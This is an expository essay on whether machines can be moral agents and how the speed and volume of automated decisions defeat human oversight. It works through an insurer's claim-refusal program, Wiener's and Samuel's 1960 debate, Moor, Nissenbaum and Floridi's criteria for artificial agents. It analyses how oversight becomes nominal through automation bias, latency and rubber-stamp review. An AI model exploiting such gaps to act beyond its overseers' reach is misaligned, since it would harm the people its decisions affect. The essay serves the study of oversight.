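# Whether machines can be moral agents, and how the speed of automated decisions undermines human oversight

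## What moral agency, responsibility and human oversight mean

Suppose a health insurer uses a program to read claims and mark some for refusal, and a doctor on its staff approves the refusals in batches without opening the files. If one batch includes a claim for a treatment that the claimant's policy plainly covers, who refused that claim?

The program, the doctor, the managers who bought the program, the engineers who wrote it and the company all had some part in the refusal. Who, if anyone, is to blame is a question for moral philosophy as well as law. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel argued over a form of it in 1960. The question arises for any automated decision system, meaning software that makes a decision or in effect settles it, with or without a person's formal approval. Some of these systems only compare a credit score with a cut-off. Others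 are AI agents, which today usually rely on a language model, take many steps and use tools such as a web browser or code editor to pursue a goal. "Agent" here is an engineering term and does not imply moral agency.

### Agents, patients and responsibility

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong. On the standard view, which Brey (2014) sets out, a moral agent can also bear responsibility for those actions. People expect normal adults to reason about right and wrong and act accordingly, and hold them accountable when they don't. They do not expect this of young children, animals, objects, or adults who cannot tell right from wrong.

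A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or to which they owe moral concern, whether or not it can act morally itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes moral status as mattering for one's own sake. An animal has moral status if there is a reason to spare it pain for its own sake, and not just because its owner would be upset. Infants and dogs are moral patients without being moral agents. A machine could be an agent without being a patient, since someone might think a program capable of wrongdoing and still see nothing wrong in deleting it. The question in the insurance case is about agency, since nobody doubts that others can wrong the claimant.

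"Responsible" has several senses, and much confusion about automated decisions comes from mixing them up. Causal responsibility means only having brought something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. A young child can also cause harm without being open to blame at all. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand to justify what one did.

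Legal responsibility is whatever the law assigns, and the law can assign it without finding fault. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Trystan Goetze recalls Helen Nissenbaum's 1990s proposal to hold software developers strictly liable for their products. Makers of hazardous materials already face strict liability, so they can owe compensation for harm even if they did nothing wrong. A court could therefore order the insurer to pay the claim without deciding who, if anyone, deserves blame.

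Answerability is the separate duty of a person or organisation to explain and justify a decision to those it affects. Goetze gives the example of a loan applicant, who can ask a human adviser for the reasons for a refusal, dispute them, and take the matter to a supervisor or regulator. When a program makes the decision, the applicant may not know whom to ask, and may have no way to raise a consideration that the program has no field for.

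### The control and knowledge conditions

Most philosophers think a person is morally responsible for an action if and only if they meet two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that the person could have made the outcome different. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

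A driver whose brakes fail without warning may know that she is about to hit a parked car, but she cannot stop, so she fails the control condition. In the encyclopedia's example for the knowledge condition, John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had control because he could easily have left the button alone, but he did not know that he was starting a treadmill.

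Either excuse can fail if the person was at fault earlier. The driver may have put off a brake repair for months, and John may have thrown away the booklet that explained the gym's equipment or ignored a warning sign above the button. John's ignorance would then be his own fault, and most philosophers would not let it excuse him. This kind of blame is derivative, meaning that a person is to blame for a later harm because of an earlier fault. In *On Derivative Moral Responsibility and the Epistemic Connection Required for Moral Responsibility*, Simkulet (2015) notes that on some views a person can be derivatively responsible even for things wholly outside their control.

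Philosophers disagree about how far back the tracing can go. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that ignorance is blameworthy only if it stems from an earlier act that the person knew at the time was wrong. If the person did that earlier act in ignorance too, we have to look back another step, and in many ordinary cases we may never find anyone who knowingly did wrong. Zimmerman's opponents think it is enough that the person could have known better. This disagreement matters a good deal for automated systems, because the people who build and buy them seldom have a particular wrong in mind.

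Philosophers also disagree about how specific the knowledge must be. Some hold that John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that Mary might break her arm. Others hold that it is enough if he believed that someone might come to harm. The insurer's doctor does not know that this claimant has a good claim, but she may know that some claimants in every batch do. She therefore lacks the relevant knowledge under the narrower requirement but may have it under the broader one.

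More time with the file would not always help a human reviewer. Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that even experts typically cannot tell which pattern in the data led a machine-learning system to a given output.

Some philosophers also criticize the control condition. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who decides to do something, while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, and Frankfurt later concluded that the availability of an alternative is irrelevant when a person acts for reasons of his own. Other philosophers dispute whether the example removes every alternative. Even if it does, it may not apply to the doctor. She signs the batch for a reason of her own, to clear her queue, but that reason has nothing to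 do with the merits of the one claim.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers, soldiers and regulators usually describe a person's role in an automated process in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In practice, this means that if the person does nothing, the decision goes ahead only in the second arrangement.

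Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which applied these terms to weapons, added "out of the loop" for systems that act without any human input. It also classed some weapons with a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop, because the supervision was so limited. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the labels also depend on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but merely on the loop if the process is keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Similarly, the insurer's doctor is in the loop if "the decision" means the formal refusal, which needs her signature, but not if it means the assessment of the claim, which the program makes alone.

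Laws nonetheless rely heavily on the idea. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes developers for offering a human in the loop as reassurance without much examination of what the oversight consists of, and cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) offers one answer to what "effective" should mean, drawing on an account with four requirements: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power and epistemic access closely resemble the control and knowledge conditions. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer's own conduct, and a doctor whose employer rewards her for speed may struggle with both.

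Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough real control over a system, not just formal control, to justify holding them responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case that does not meet this requirement, in which an organisation names a manager as responsible who neither understands the system nor can change it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that maintain only the appearance of control. It recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently, and whether they were ever able to change an outcome.

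### Latency and throughput

Speed can undermine human oversight in two ways. The latency problem arises when a single decision takes effect before a person can notice it, understand it and stop it. The throughput problem arises when decisions come faster than the available people can properly examine them, even if each one could wait.

The latency problem arises when a person needs more time to notice, understand and stop a decision than the decision takes to have its effect. The person then cannot prevent that effect by watching the system. Human Rights Watch quotes the military analyst Peter W. Singer as saying that the operator of C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has half a second to override it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) concludes more generally that real-time monitoring is impossible for systems that run faster than humans can react.

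Throughput depends on whether there are enough staff for the workload. Suppose the insurer's program marks 1,200 claims a day for refusal and a doctor needs ten minutes to read each file properly. A doctor who works eight hours can read 48 files, so the insurer would need 25 doctors. If it employs only one, and she approves all 1,200 refusals, she has an average of 24 seconds for each claim.

Problems of speed and volume need different remedies. Hiring 24 more doctors would solve the insurer's problem, but 24 more operators would not give anyone longer than half a second to stop a gun. Delaying each decision by an hour would give an overseer time to react, but if decisions keep arriving faster than people can read them, the delay only builds a backlog. Some situations combine both problems. An older wording of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons allowed human-supervised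 weapons to defend bases and ships against ["time-critical or saturation attacks"], meaning attacks that come too fast or too many at once.

Human review tends to get worse long before there are too many decisions for people to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists several ways this happens. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Another is decision fatigue, in which reviewers receive so many requests for approval that they start approving by reflex. Over time, people may also lose the skill to judge the outputs at all. These reviewers still have the formal power to say no, so an organisation chart showing that power is poor evidence of control.

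### The argument and four responses

These definitions make it possible to state exactly why fast machines seem to threaten responsibility:

1. Someone is morally responsible for a decision only if they are a moral agent who had control over it and knowledge of it.
2. The algorithm is not a moral agent.
3. When the algorithm decides faster, or more often, than people can follow, no person controls or knows the individual decision.
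4. So nobody is morally responsible for that decision.

Goetze gives a closely related argument, in which control fails because no person approves the decision and knowledge fails because nobody can predict it. Here, they fail because the decisions are too fast and too numerous. Latency mainly undermines control, because an operator may learn everything about a decision from the records, but too late to change it. Throughput mainly undermines knowledge, because the doctor could stop any refusal if she knew which ones to stop. Premise 1 requires both control and knowledge, so losing either is enough for the argument to work.

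The conclusion concerns only the individual decision. Someone may still be to blame for installing the program, and the conclusion does not remove anyone's legal liability. It also follows only if "person" in premise 3 covers companies as well as human beings, because otherwise the insurer itself could be responsible. When the conclusion holds but blame still seems appropriate, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

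Premise 2 has long had practical adherents. Goetze reproduces a slide from an IBM presentation of 1979 which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and infers that a computer must never make a management decision. That inference goes straight from premise 2 to a restriction on machines, but it is only one of four ways to respond to the argument:

- Deny premise 2 and count the algorithm as a moral agent, as Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, did for some software, though the agents they describe need have neither minds nor responsibility.
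- Deny premise 3 by locating control earlier, with the people who design the system and set limits on what it may do, for instance through the "bounded permissions" that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends.
- Deny premise 1 by allowing responsibility without fault, on the model of a parent who apologises and makes amends for what a child has done.
- Accept the conclusion and restrict the machines, as Human Rights Watch proposed when it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

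## 1960 to 1996: Wiener's argument from speed, Samuel's reply and what followed

Norbert Wiener presented premise 3 of the argument, that people cannot follow decisions that come fast enough, in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. Wiener taught mathematics at MIT and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The journal *Science* printed a version of the lecture the following May, and Arthur Samuel, who worked on computers at IBM, replied in the same journal that September.

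### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People often took this to mean that a machine's makers can intervene whenever they like. Wiener granted that the makers may in principle be able to understand every element of its behaviour, but possibly only after the machine has finished its task, or even generations later.

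A machine only has to be quicker than people, not more intelligent, to get ahead of them in this way. Wiener's main example was Samuel's own program, which played checkers and learned from its games. Moor (1979) describes how it worked in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach by adding up weighted features of the board. It played many games, sometimes against itself, and changed the weights according to which features turned out to matter. Nobody could check its choices against a complete list of possible games. Samuel estimated that a full search would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move and take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. According to Wiener, such a program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

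Wiener then turned to the people who are supposed to stop a machine when it goes wrong. People act by feedback, sensing the results of what they do and correcting themselves. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener thought that the operator of a fast machine could be in a similar state, with a working off switch but finding out too late that she should use it. This complicates the division between the control and knowledge conditions, since someone who can stop a machine but lacks timely information does not really control it.

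The delay can also be long. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. The bottles pile up no faster than a person can count, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying them and that he should have stopped production.

Wiener concluded that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot intervene, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment for his son's death in a factory.

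Wiener's military example shows why this advice is hard to follow. He thought learning machines might one day control the launch of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country. People normally find and correct such mistakes by watching what happens, but they cannot do that with a machine that acts quickly and irrevocably.

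Wiener also claimed more generally that any two controllers operating on very different time scales will work badly together, whichever is faster. Someone adjusting a slow shower, for example, acts faster than the water responds. She keeps turning the tap before she feels the effect of the last turn, and scalds herself. Wiener's own example was the scientist, whose working life is short compared with the development of science, in which he said 50 years are like a day in an individual's life. A scientist may believe that his work serves human ends but not live to see whether it does. Wiener called the problems of fast machines only "quasi-moral" and thought the scientist's problem was more directly moral.

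### A time condition for oversight

Wiener gave no formula, but his argument suggests one. The following formulation is new here and applies to single decisions:

Oversight of a decision works only if a person can notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before it is too late to prevent or undo the effect.

In symbols, *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*, where the clock starts when the machine makes the decision. The time *n* includes any delay before a sign of trouble reaches the person.

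Wiener mentioned a car that may hit a wall before the driver can stop it. Suppose the car is moving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a wall comes into view 30 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. The driver must start braking within the first 16.2 metres, which the car covers in about 1.2 seconds. Suppose she takes 0.5 seconds to notice the wall, 0.4 to understand that it blocks the road, 0.2 to decide and 0.4 to move her foot. She then starts braking after 1.5 seconds, which is 0.3 seconds too late.

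Without braking, the car would reach the wall after about 2.2 seconds, well after the deadline to begin braking. In the last second, the driver can see the wall but can't avoid hitting it. Braking late still reduces her speed at impact from 50 km/h to about 29. At a starting speed of 30 km/h, she would have 3 seconds to begin braking, twice as long as she needs.

Nuclear weapons raised the same difficulty when Wiener was writing. The historian Hong (2004) points out in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that a president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. With missiles, he had only a few minutes to decide, and nobody could recall them after launch. If officers needed twenty minutes to discover that a warning of attack was false, a president could safely send the bombers at once and call them back, but he could not do the same with missiles. The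 officers would take the same time in both cases, and only *T* would differ.

A designer can therefore help an overseer by slowing the machine down, giving earlier warnings or making the effects reversible. Where none of these is possible, the designer can only follow Wiener's advice about purpose. The trading failures of 2010 to 2013 later tested the condition in real markets.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee good oversight, since a person with plenty of time can still misjudge. It also does not address the throughput problem, since the insurer's doctor may have months to correct any one refusal on appeal and still have too many files to read. The length of *T* also depends on the effect in question. The insurer can pay a bill six months late, but a patient who needed the treatment this week may have lost its benefit permanently.

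### Samuel's reply

Samuel denied that machines have any will of their own. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as writing that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. The version in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the phrase "Wiener to the contrary", so he was deliberately reasserting the belief that Wiener had attacked.

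His reason was that a machine's apparent intentions come from its programmer. The programmer specifies some of them in advance, and the machine derives others from these by following the programmer's rules. In the checkers program, the goal of winning came from Samuel. If the program came to favour a certain arrangement of pieces, that was because of Samuel's rules for changing the weights. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Many philosophers would reject that choice, because they think people can have a will even if physical causes determine everything they do. Later writers developed the argument from the absence of a will or mind in much more detail.

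Samuel's reply supports premise 2 of the argument, that the algorithm is not a moral agent, but does not address premise 3. Even if every intention in the checkers program was ultimately his, he could not work out why it preferred a particular move in the time the program took to make it. Similarly, the driver may be unable to stop the car before it hits the wall, even though the car has no will.

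Both men can therefore be right, and Wiener himself had denied that machines have a will. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) quoted a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener traced the dangers of the machine to human "stupidities and shortcomings" and not to any independent will. Samuel thought this was still true. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener again saw the main danger as coming from people, this time from their intellectual laziness about what machines can and cannot do.

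The two did disagree about other things. Wiener said the checkers program showed originality, which Samuel's principle seems to rule out. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up directing their masters, and he warned that machines might come to dominate people. Samuel had good reason to object to this language, which suggests a machine with aims of its own, but the argument from speed does not depend on it.

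Someone might also use Samuel's reply to answer the responsibility argument. If the intentions are the programmer's, perhaps the programmer is responsible for whatever follows. But a program may derive by rule an intention that the programmer never had in mind and would have rejected. Whether he then meets the knowledge condition depends on how specific his knowledge must be. Samuel did not know which moves his program would find, but he knew it would find moves he had not thought of, because he built it to do that.

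Samuel continued to disagree with Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in the 1981 comments he judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. In the same comments, he counted a million-fold speed advantage over the brain among computers' strengths, but did not discuss what it might mean for the people in charge of them.

### Weizenbaum and Moor on what to delegate

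By the 1970s, the debate had moved on to which decisions people should hand over at all. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. In a 1976 book, he argued that people should never let computers make important decisions. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is calculation, so people can eventually program a computer to do it. Choosing comes from judgment, which includes emotions and other things people can't quantify, and Weizenbaum thought computers would always lack the compassion and wisdom it needs.

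He admitted that a computer might reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but held that it would always reach them on a basis that no human being should accept. He would have objected just as much to a slow computer with a perfect record. His distinction also raises a problem for human review. The insurer's doctor has compassion and judgment, but with 24 seconds for each claim she has little chance to use either. If choosing requires judgment, she is hardly choosing, even though she signs the refusals.

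Moor disagreed with Weizenbaum and argued that computers already make decisions in a full sense, since the checkers program finds the available moves, evaluates them and selects one. In his view, those who reply that people merely use computers to make decisions confuse the power to decide with the ability to decide. Power comes from a person's position and authority, as with an elected president, and people can hand it to a machine. Whether the machine has the ability is a separate, empirical question. In these terms, the insurer's doctor keeps the power to decide each claim, but her workload takes away the ability.

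Moor would judge a computer's ability by its record of past decisions and the reasons it gave for them. The record is enough where the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but reasons matter more where people disagree about what counts as correct. His example was MYCIN, a program with over 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It could explain how it had reached a conclusion, so a physician could check its advice without knowing its overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

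This partly answers Wiener. If a machine has a long record under clear standards, people can have good grounds for trusting its next decision without following it as it happens. The answer works less well for insurance claims, where it is often debatable whether a treatment was necessary. Someone then has to read the program's reasons, which takes time the doctor does not have.

Moor accused Weizenbaum of confusing lack of information with lack of competence. A physician from another culture may treat a community's illnesses better than any of its members, and a computer that never catches an infection may still know how to treat one. Moor also found Weizenbaum's word "bases" ambiguous. It could refer to a computer's internal workings or to the reasons it gives, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable. Moor's criticism is fair against the claim that computers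 must always decide badly or on alien grounds, but it is a weaker answer to the view that a defendant is owed judgment by another human being, however good the machine's reasons are.

Moor then rejected three general rules for limiting computers. He argued that people should sometimes give up decisions they would like to make, for instance if a computer could save many more patients. They should also sometimes accept a less competent computer to spare people dull or dangerous work. He found the third rule, that computers should never make decisions humans cannot override, the most reasonable. But he asked readers to imagine that computers drive much more safely than people and that accidents soar whenever people override them. In that case, he argued, it would be better to remove the override.

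Wiener and Moor both used cars, and the time condition helps connect their examples. A driver who lacks time to understand what the computer is doing can only leave it alone or act on a guess, and a guess may well be worse. So where people fail the condition, an override can add danger without adding control. But the case for removing the override rests on the computer's record, which may not reveal a fault that appears once in ten million journeys. Without an override, nobody will be able to step in when that fault appears.

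Moor thought that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. Wiener gave similar advice about purpose, but he argued from speed, whereas Moor argued from the fact that people want computers to serve human ends. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that such a limit is impossible, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. For example, the cut-off score in the insurer's program implies how bad it is to wrongly refuse a sick person compared with wrongly paying a healthy one, even if no manager has decided this.

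Moor thought that people remain responsible for the decisions they hand over to computers. The computers he discussed can cause an outcome but are not legally or morally responsible for it. People therefore have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why a computer is better than a person for the job. He feared that economic pressure would discourage them from asking.

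### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined in 1996 why people so often escape this kind of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists her among the writers who treat accountability or answerability as a crucial part of responsibility. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum herself, summarize the four barriers to accountability that she found in computing:

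- Many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it.
- Bugs: developers treat errors in software as unavoidable and so shrug off responsibility for them.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor.
- Ownership without liability: companies own and sell software without answering for the harm it does.

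One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that it gave patients massive overdoses at least six times between June 1985 and January 1987, killing or severely injuring the patient each time. Operators sometimes made mistakes, but the main causes were software errors and the manufacturer's failure to follow proper engineering practices. Blaming the accidents on "a bug" would have been correct about the immediate cause but would have overlooked the practices that let the bug reach patients.

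The scapegoat barrier gives Samuel's point a practical use. If a computer has no will, people who say it made the decision are often hiding a decision of their own. Moor had already imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. In 1981, Samuel likewise accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

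Nissenbaum's barriers differ from a responsibility gap because several people may meet the conditions for blame, but others cannot identify them or law and custom excuse them. In such cases, better records, stricter engineering standards or the strict liability she proposed could help a great deal.

None of the four barriers depends on speed, and removing them would not make a fast machine easier to stop. A trader might write a program alone, make no programming errors, never blame the computer and accept full liability for losses. The program could still do serious harm before he noticed anything wrong. Whether he was to blame would then depend largely on what he knew, or should have known, when he started it.

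## 2001 to 2008: Floridi and Sanders on moral agents without minds

Samuel thought that a machine without a will could only carry out the intentions of its makers. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and J.W. Sanders, a computer scientist, were willing to grant that programs have no minds, but did not think this settled whether a program can be a moral agent. At Oxford, they proposed a definition of moral agency that does not mention minds or blame.

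Floridi thought ethics had become lopsided. Since the 1960s, environmental philosophers had added animals and ecosystems to the class of moral patients, but most philosophers still counted only human beings, or groups of them such as companies, as moral agents. Individuals therefore carried more and more responsibility, and Floridi wanted to enlarge the class of agents as well.

### Artificial evil

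Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, which people are responsible for (such as torture), from natural evil (such as earthquakes). In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), Floridi and Sanders argued that technology keeps turning natural evil into moral evil. A death from smallpox was once a natural evil, but any future death from it would be a moral one, because people now know how to prevent the disease.

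Floridi and Sanders thought that some harms fit neither category. One example is a computer-based monitor that restarts during an operation because its software conflicts with other programs in use, which puts the patient at greater risk. They called such harms artificial evil. They defined an evil action as one that severely and unnecessarily damages, or could damage, the person or thing it affects. This definition depends on the damage and not on anyone's intention, so an action can be evil even if nobody is to blame for it.

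Floridi and Sanders considered the objection that artificial evil is really just the moral evil of the makers. If God would be to blame for earthquakes in a world he created, programmers would seem to be to blame for what their programs do. Floridi and Sanders accepted this for things like pollution, which depends directly on what people do. For programs that regulate themselves, they preferred to compare the makers to parents, who may be partly to blame for what their child does, though the child's wrongs do not normally become theirs.

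The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks because children gradually take over responsibility from their parents. A program never does this, so nobody is responsible once its makers no longer are. Floridi and Sanders also compared artificial agents to pets, but people usually hold owners responsible when their dogs bite.

Floridi and Sanders also discussed programs that make random choices. Someone who gives you a coin, they argued, is hardly responsible for what you decide by tossing it. That seems right, but you are still responsible for deciding by a coin toss. An insurer that lets a program settle claims is like the person who tosses the coin, not the one who supplied it.

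Floridi and Sanders had a stronger argument about how people get software. A buyer once had a contract with a software engineer, who was responsible for how the program performed. By 2001, a user could get a program with a few mouse clicks, and it could run without the user knowing, with nobody clearly responsible for it. But this is closer to Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability than to a responsibility gap, since someone may well be to blame but hard to find.

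### Levels of abstraction

Three years later, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders turned from evil actions to the agents that perform them. Floridi later revised the paper as a book chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014). The argument begins with a method for describing things. An observable is a variable with a set of possible values and a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. Examples are room temperature in degrees and whether a claim was refused (yes or no). A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

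In Floridi's example, we overhear three people discussing an unnamed object. Anne says it has an anti-theft device and has had one owner. Ben says it has a replacement engine and worn leather. Carole says its market value is stable but its spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, and each describes it at a different level. A potential buyer might use both Anne's observables and Ben's, which gives a lower, or more detailed, level than Anne's alone.

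The same applies to the insurer's program. The claimant can see what she submitted and the letter she got back. The doctor may also see a score. An engineer can inspect the code and the records used to train the program.

Floridi and Sanders held that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a level of abstraction. Floridi argued that some answers are still better than others, because people can compare levels by how much they explain or how well they fit the data. In the same way, a street map is better than a geological map for finding a hotel.

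### Three criteria for an agent

The state of a system at a given moment consists of the values of its observables, and its transition rules determine how it moves from one state to the next. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* gives three criteria for agency, which a system must meet at the chosen level:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a stimulus.
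- Adaptability: the system can change the transition rules by which its state changes.

The following table applies them to a thermostat, a reminder program with fixed rules and a spam filter that learns from its user.

| System | What the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature, setting, heater | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reminder program | Entries and reminders, but not the internal clock | Yes | Yes | No | No |
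| Learning spam filter | Incoming mail, sorted mail and the user's corrections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same filter | All of that, plus the code and stored data | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The thermostat only reacts to the temperature and the setting. The reminder program can also act without being prompted, as when it sends a message at nine o'clock, but it always follows the same rules. The spam filter sorts mail as it arrives and goes through old mail again overnight. After its user moves a few newsletters out of the spam folder, it starts letting similar ones through, so its rules appear to have changed.

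In the last row, an engineer who reads the filter's code sees one fixed rule for updating its stored data and another for sorting mail by that data. Only the data change, so at her level the filter is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

Floridi's main illustration of this is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position, and the coloured beads in a box stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, he removes the beads he drew. After a tie, he puts each one back with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

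Suppose a box holds three red beads, three blue and three green, so the chance of playing red is one in three. If Menace plays red and loses, two of the eight remaining beads are red, and the chance falls to one in four. If it plays red and wins, six of the twelve beads are red, and the chance rises to one in two. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer can see. An observer who watches one game cannot tell that it learns, so at that level it is not an agent. Over a whole tournament the observer can see its play change, so at that level it is. But if the observer can also see the beads and read the operator's instructions, Menace is again not an agent, because those instructions never change.

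These levels also help explain the difficulty the insurer's doctor faces. She is like the person who watches one game. If the program has gradually learned to refuse more claims of a certain kind, she can't see that in a single file, however carefully she reads it. A colleague who compared six months of refusals might notice at once.

### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi counted an action as morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent as a moral agent if it can perform such an action. To judge the agent, people choose a threshold function, which takes the values of the observables and gives a result, usually a number. They also agree on a tolerance, the highest value they will accept. In the 2004 version, an agent is morally good if all its actions keep the result within the tolerance, and evil if any action exceeds it.

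For a spam filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. Suppose a filter handles 1,000 messages a week and its users agree on a weekly tolerance of 1%. It makes 8 mistakes in the first week, 13 in the second and 4 in the third, so its error rates are 0.8%, 1.3% and 0.4%. The filter is evil because it exceeded the tolerance in the second week.

Over the three weeks, however, the filter made 25 mistakes in 3,000 messages, or about 0.83%. It would have been good if its users had applied the same tolerance to the whole three weeks, or if they had set a weekly tolerance of 2%. It is also hard to say which action violated the threshold. The eleventh mistake of the second week took the filter over its limit, but that mistake may have been no worse than the ten before it. The revised version calls an agent evil "insofar as" its actions violate the threshold, which at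 least allows for degrees.

The function also treats all mistakes alike. Eight advertisements in the inbox are a nuisance, but eight hospital letters in the spam folder could make someone miss an operation. Users could count each lost letter as five mistakes, but they would have to choose that number themselves. Floridi acknowledged that people use ethical judgment to set the tolerance. The filter can meet or miss a standard but has no part in setting it, and Moor thought the line should be drawn in roughly the same place.

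A threshold can help with the throughput problem, because people can check a rate without checking every decision. Suppose that 5% of the insurer's 1,200 daily refusals are wrong. Instead of approving whole batches, the doctor reads 48 randomly chosen refusals a day. She has about a 9% chance of finding no mistakes in one day. Over five days, she reads 240 files and can expect to find about 12 mistakes, and she is almost certain to find at least one.

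She would then have good evidence against the program. But in those five days it would have wrongly refused about 300 claims, and she would have seen only 12 of them. She can learn from a threshold that the program is bad, but not which other claimants it has wronged. A threshold helps even less with latency, because a violation shows up only after the harmful action.

### Accountable but not responsible

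Floridi and Sanders distinguished accountability from responsibility. In their sense, an agent is accountable for something morally good or bad if the agent is its source. Responsibility also requires the right kind of intentions, so an agent can be accountable for an action without being responsible for it.

Floridi's human example is Oedipus, who tried to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother but did both without knowing it. He was the source of these evils but was not to blame for them. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would likewise be accountable but not responsible, if it meets the criteria for agency.

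Floridi and Sanders used the word "accountable" in an unusual way. They did not mean that a program must explain itself or accept a penalty, which is how many people would understand "the program is accountable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that responsibility sometimes overlaps with accountability.

They did think that people could censure artificial agents, in ways that roughly match what societies do to human offenders:

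- People can monitor and modify the agent, as they try to change a person's behaviour through disapproval.
- They can move it to a disconnected part of the network, as they isolate a prisoner.
- They can delete it without a backup, which corresponds to the death penalty.

Antivirus programs already did much the same to infected files by repairing, quarantining or deleting them. Floridi did not regard any of this as punishment, just as people who build higher banks to stop a flood are not punishing the river.

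The practical advantage is that a manager can switch off the insurer's program when it exceeds its tolerance, before anyone works out who is to blame. Floridi also hoped that people would be less tempted to blame some human being no matter what.

Correcting a program does much less for the claimant. Even after a perfect repair, she has no explanation and nobody has paid for her treatment. Accountability in this sense cannot replace answerability, which only people and organisations can provide. Floridi did not mean to excuse the people involved, and in 2016 he proposed a separate account of how they share responsibility.

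### Four objections and Floridi's replies

Floridi supported the definition with a thought experiment. A security camera shows H and W looking after patients in a hospital. Both respond to the patients, act without prompting and change their methods based on what has worked. H then kills a patient, and W cures one. One is a human and the other a machine, but the camera does not show which. Floridi argued that viewers who cannot tell them apart should accept that both are moral agents.

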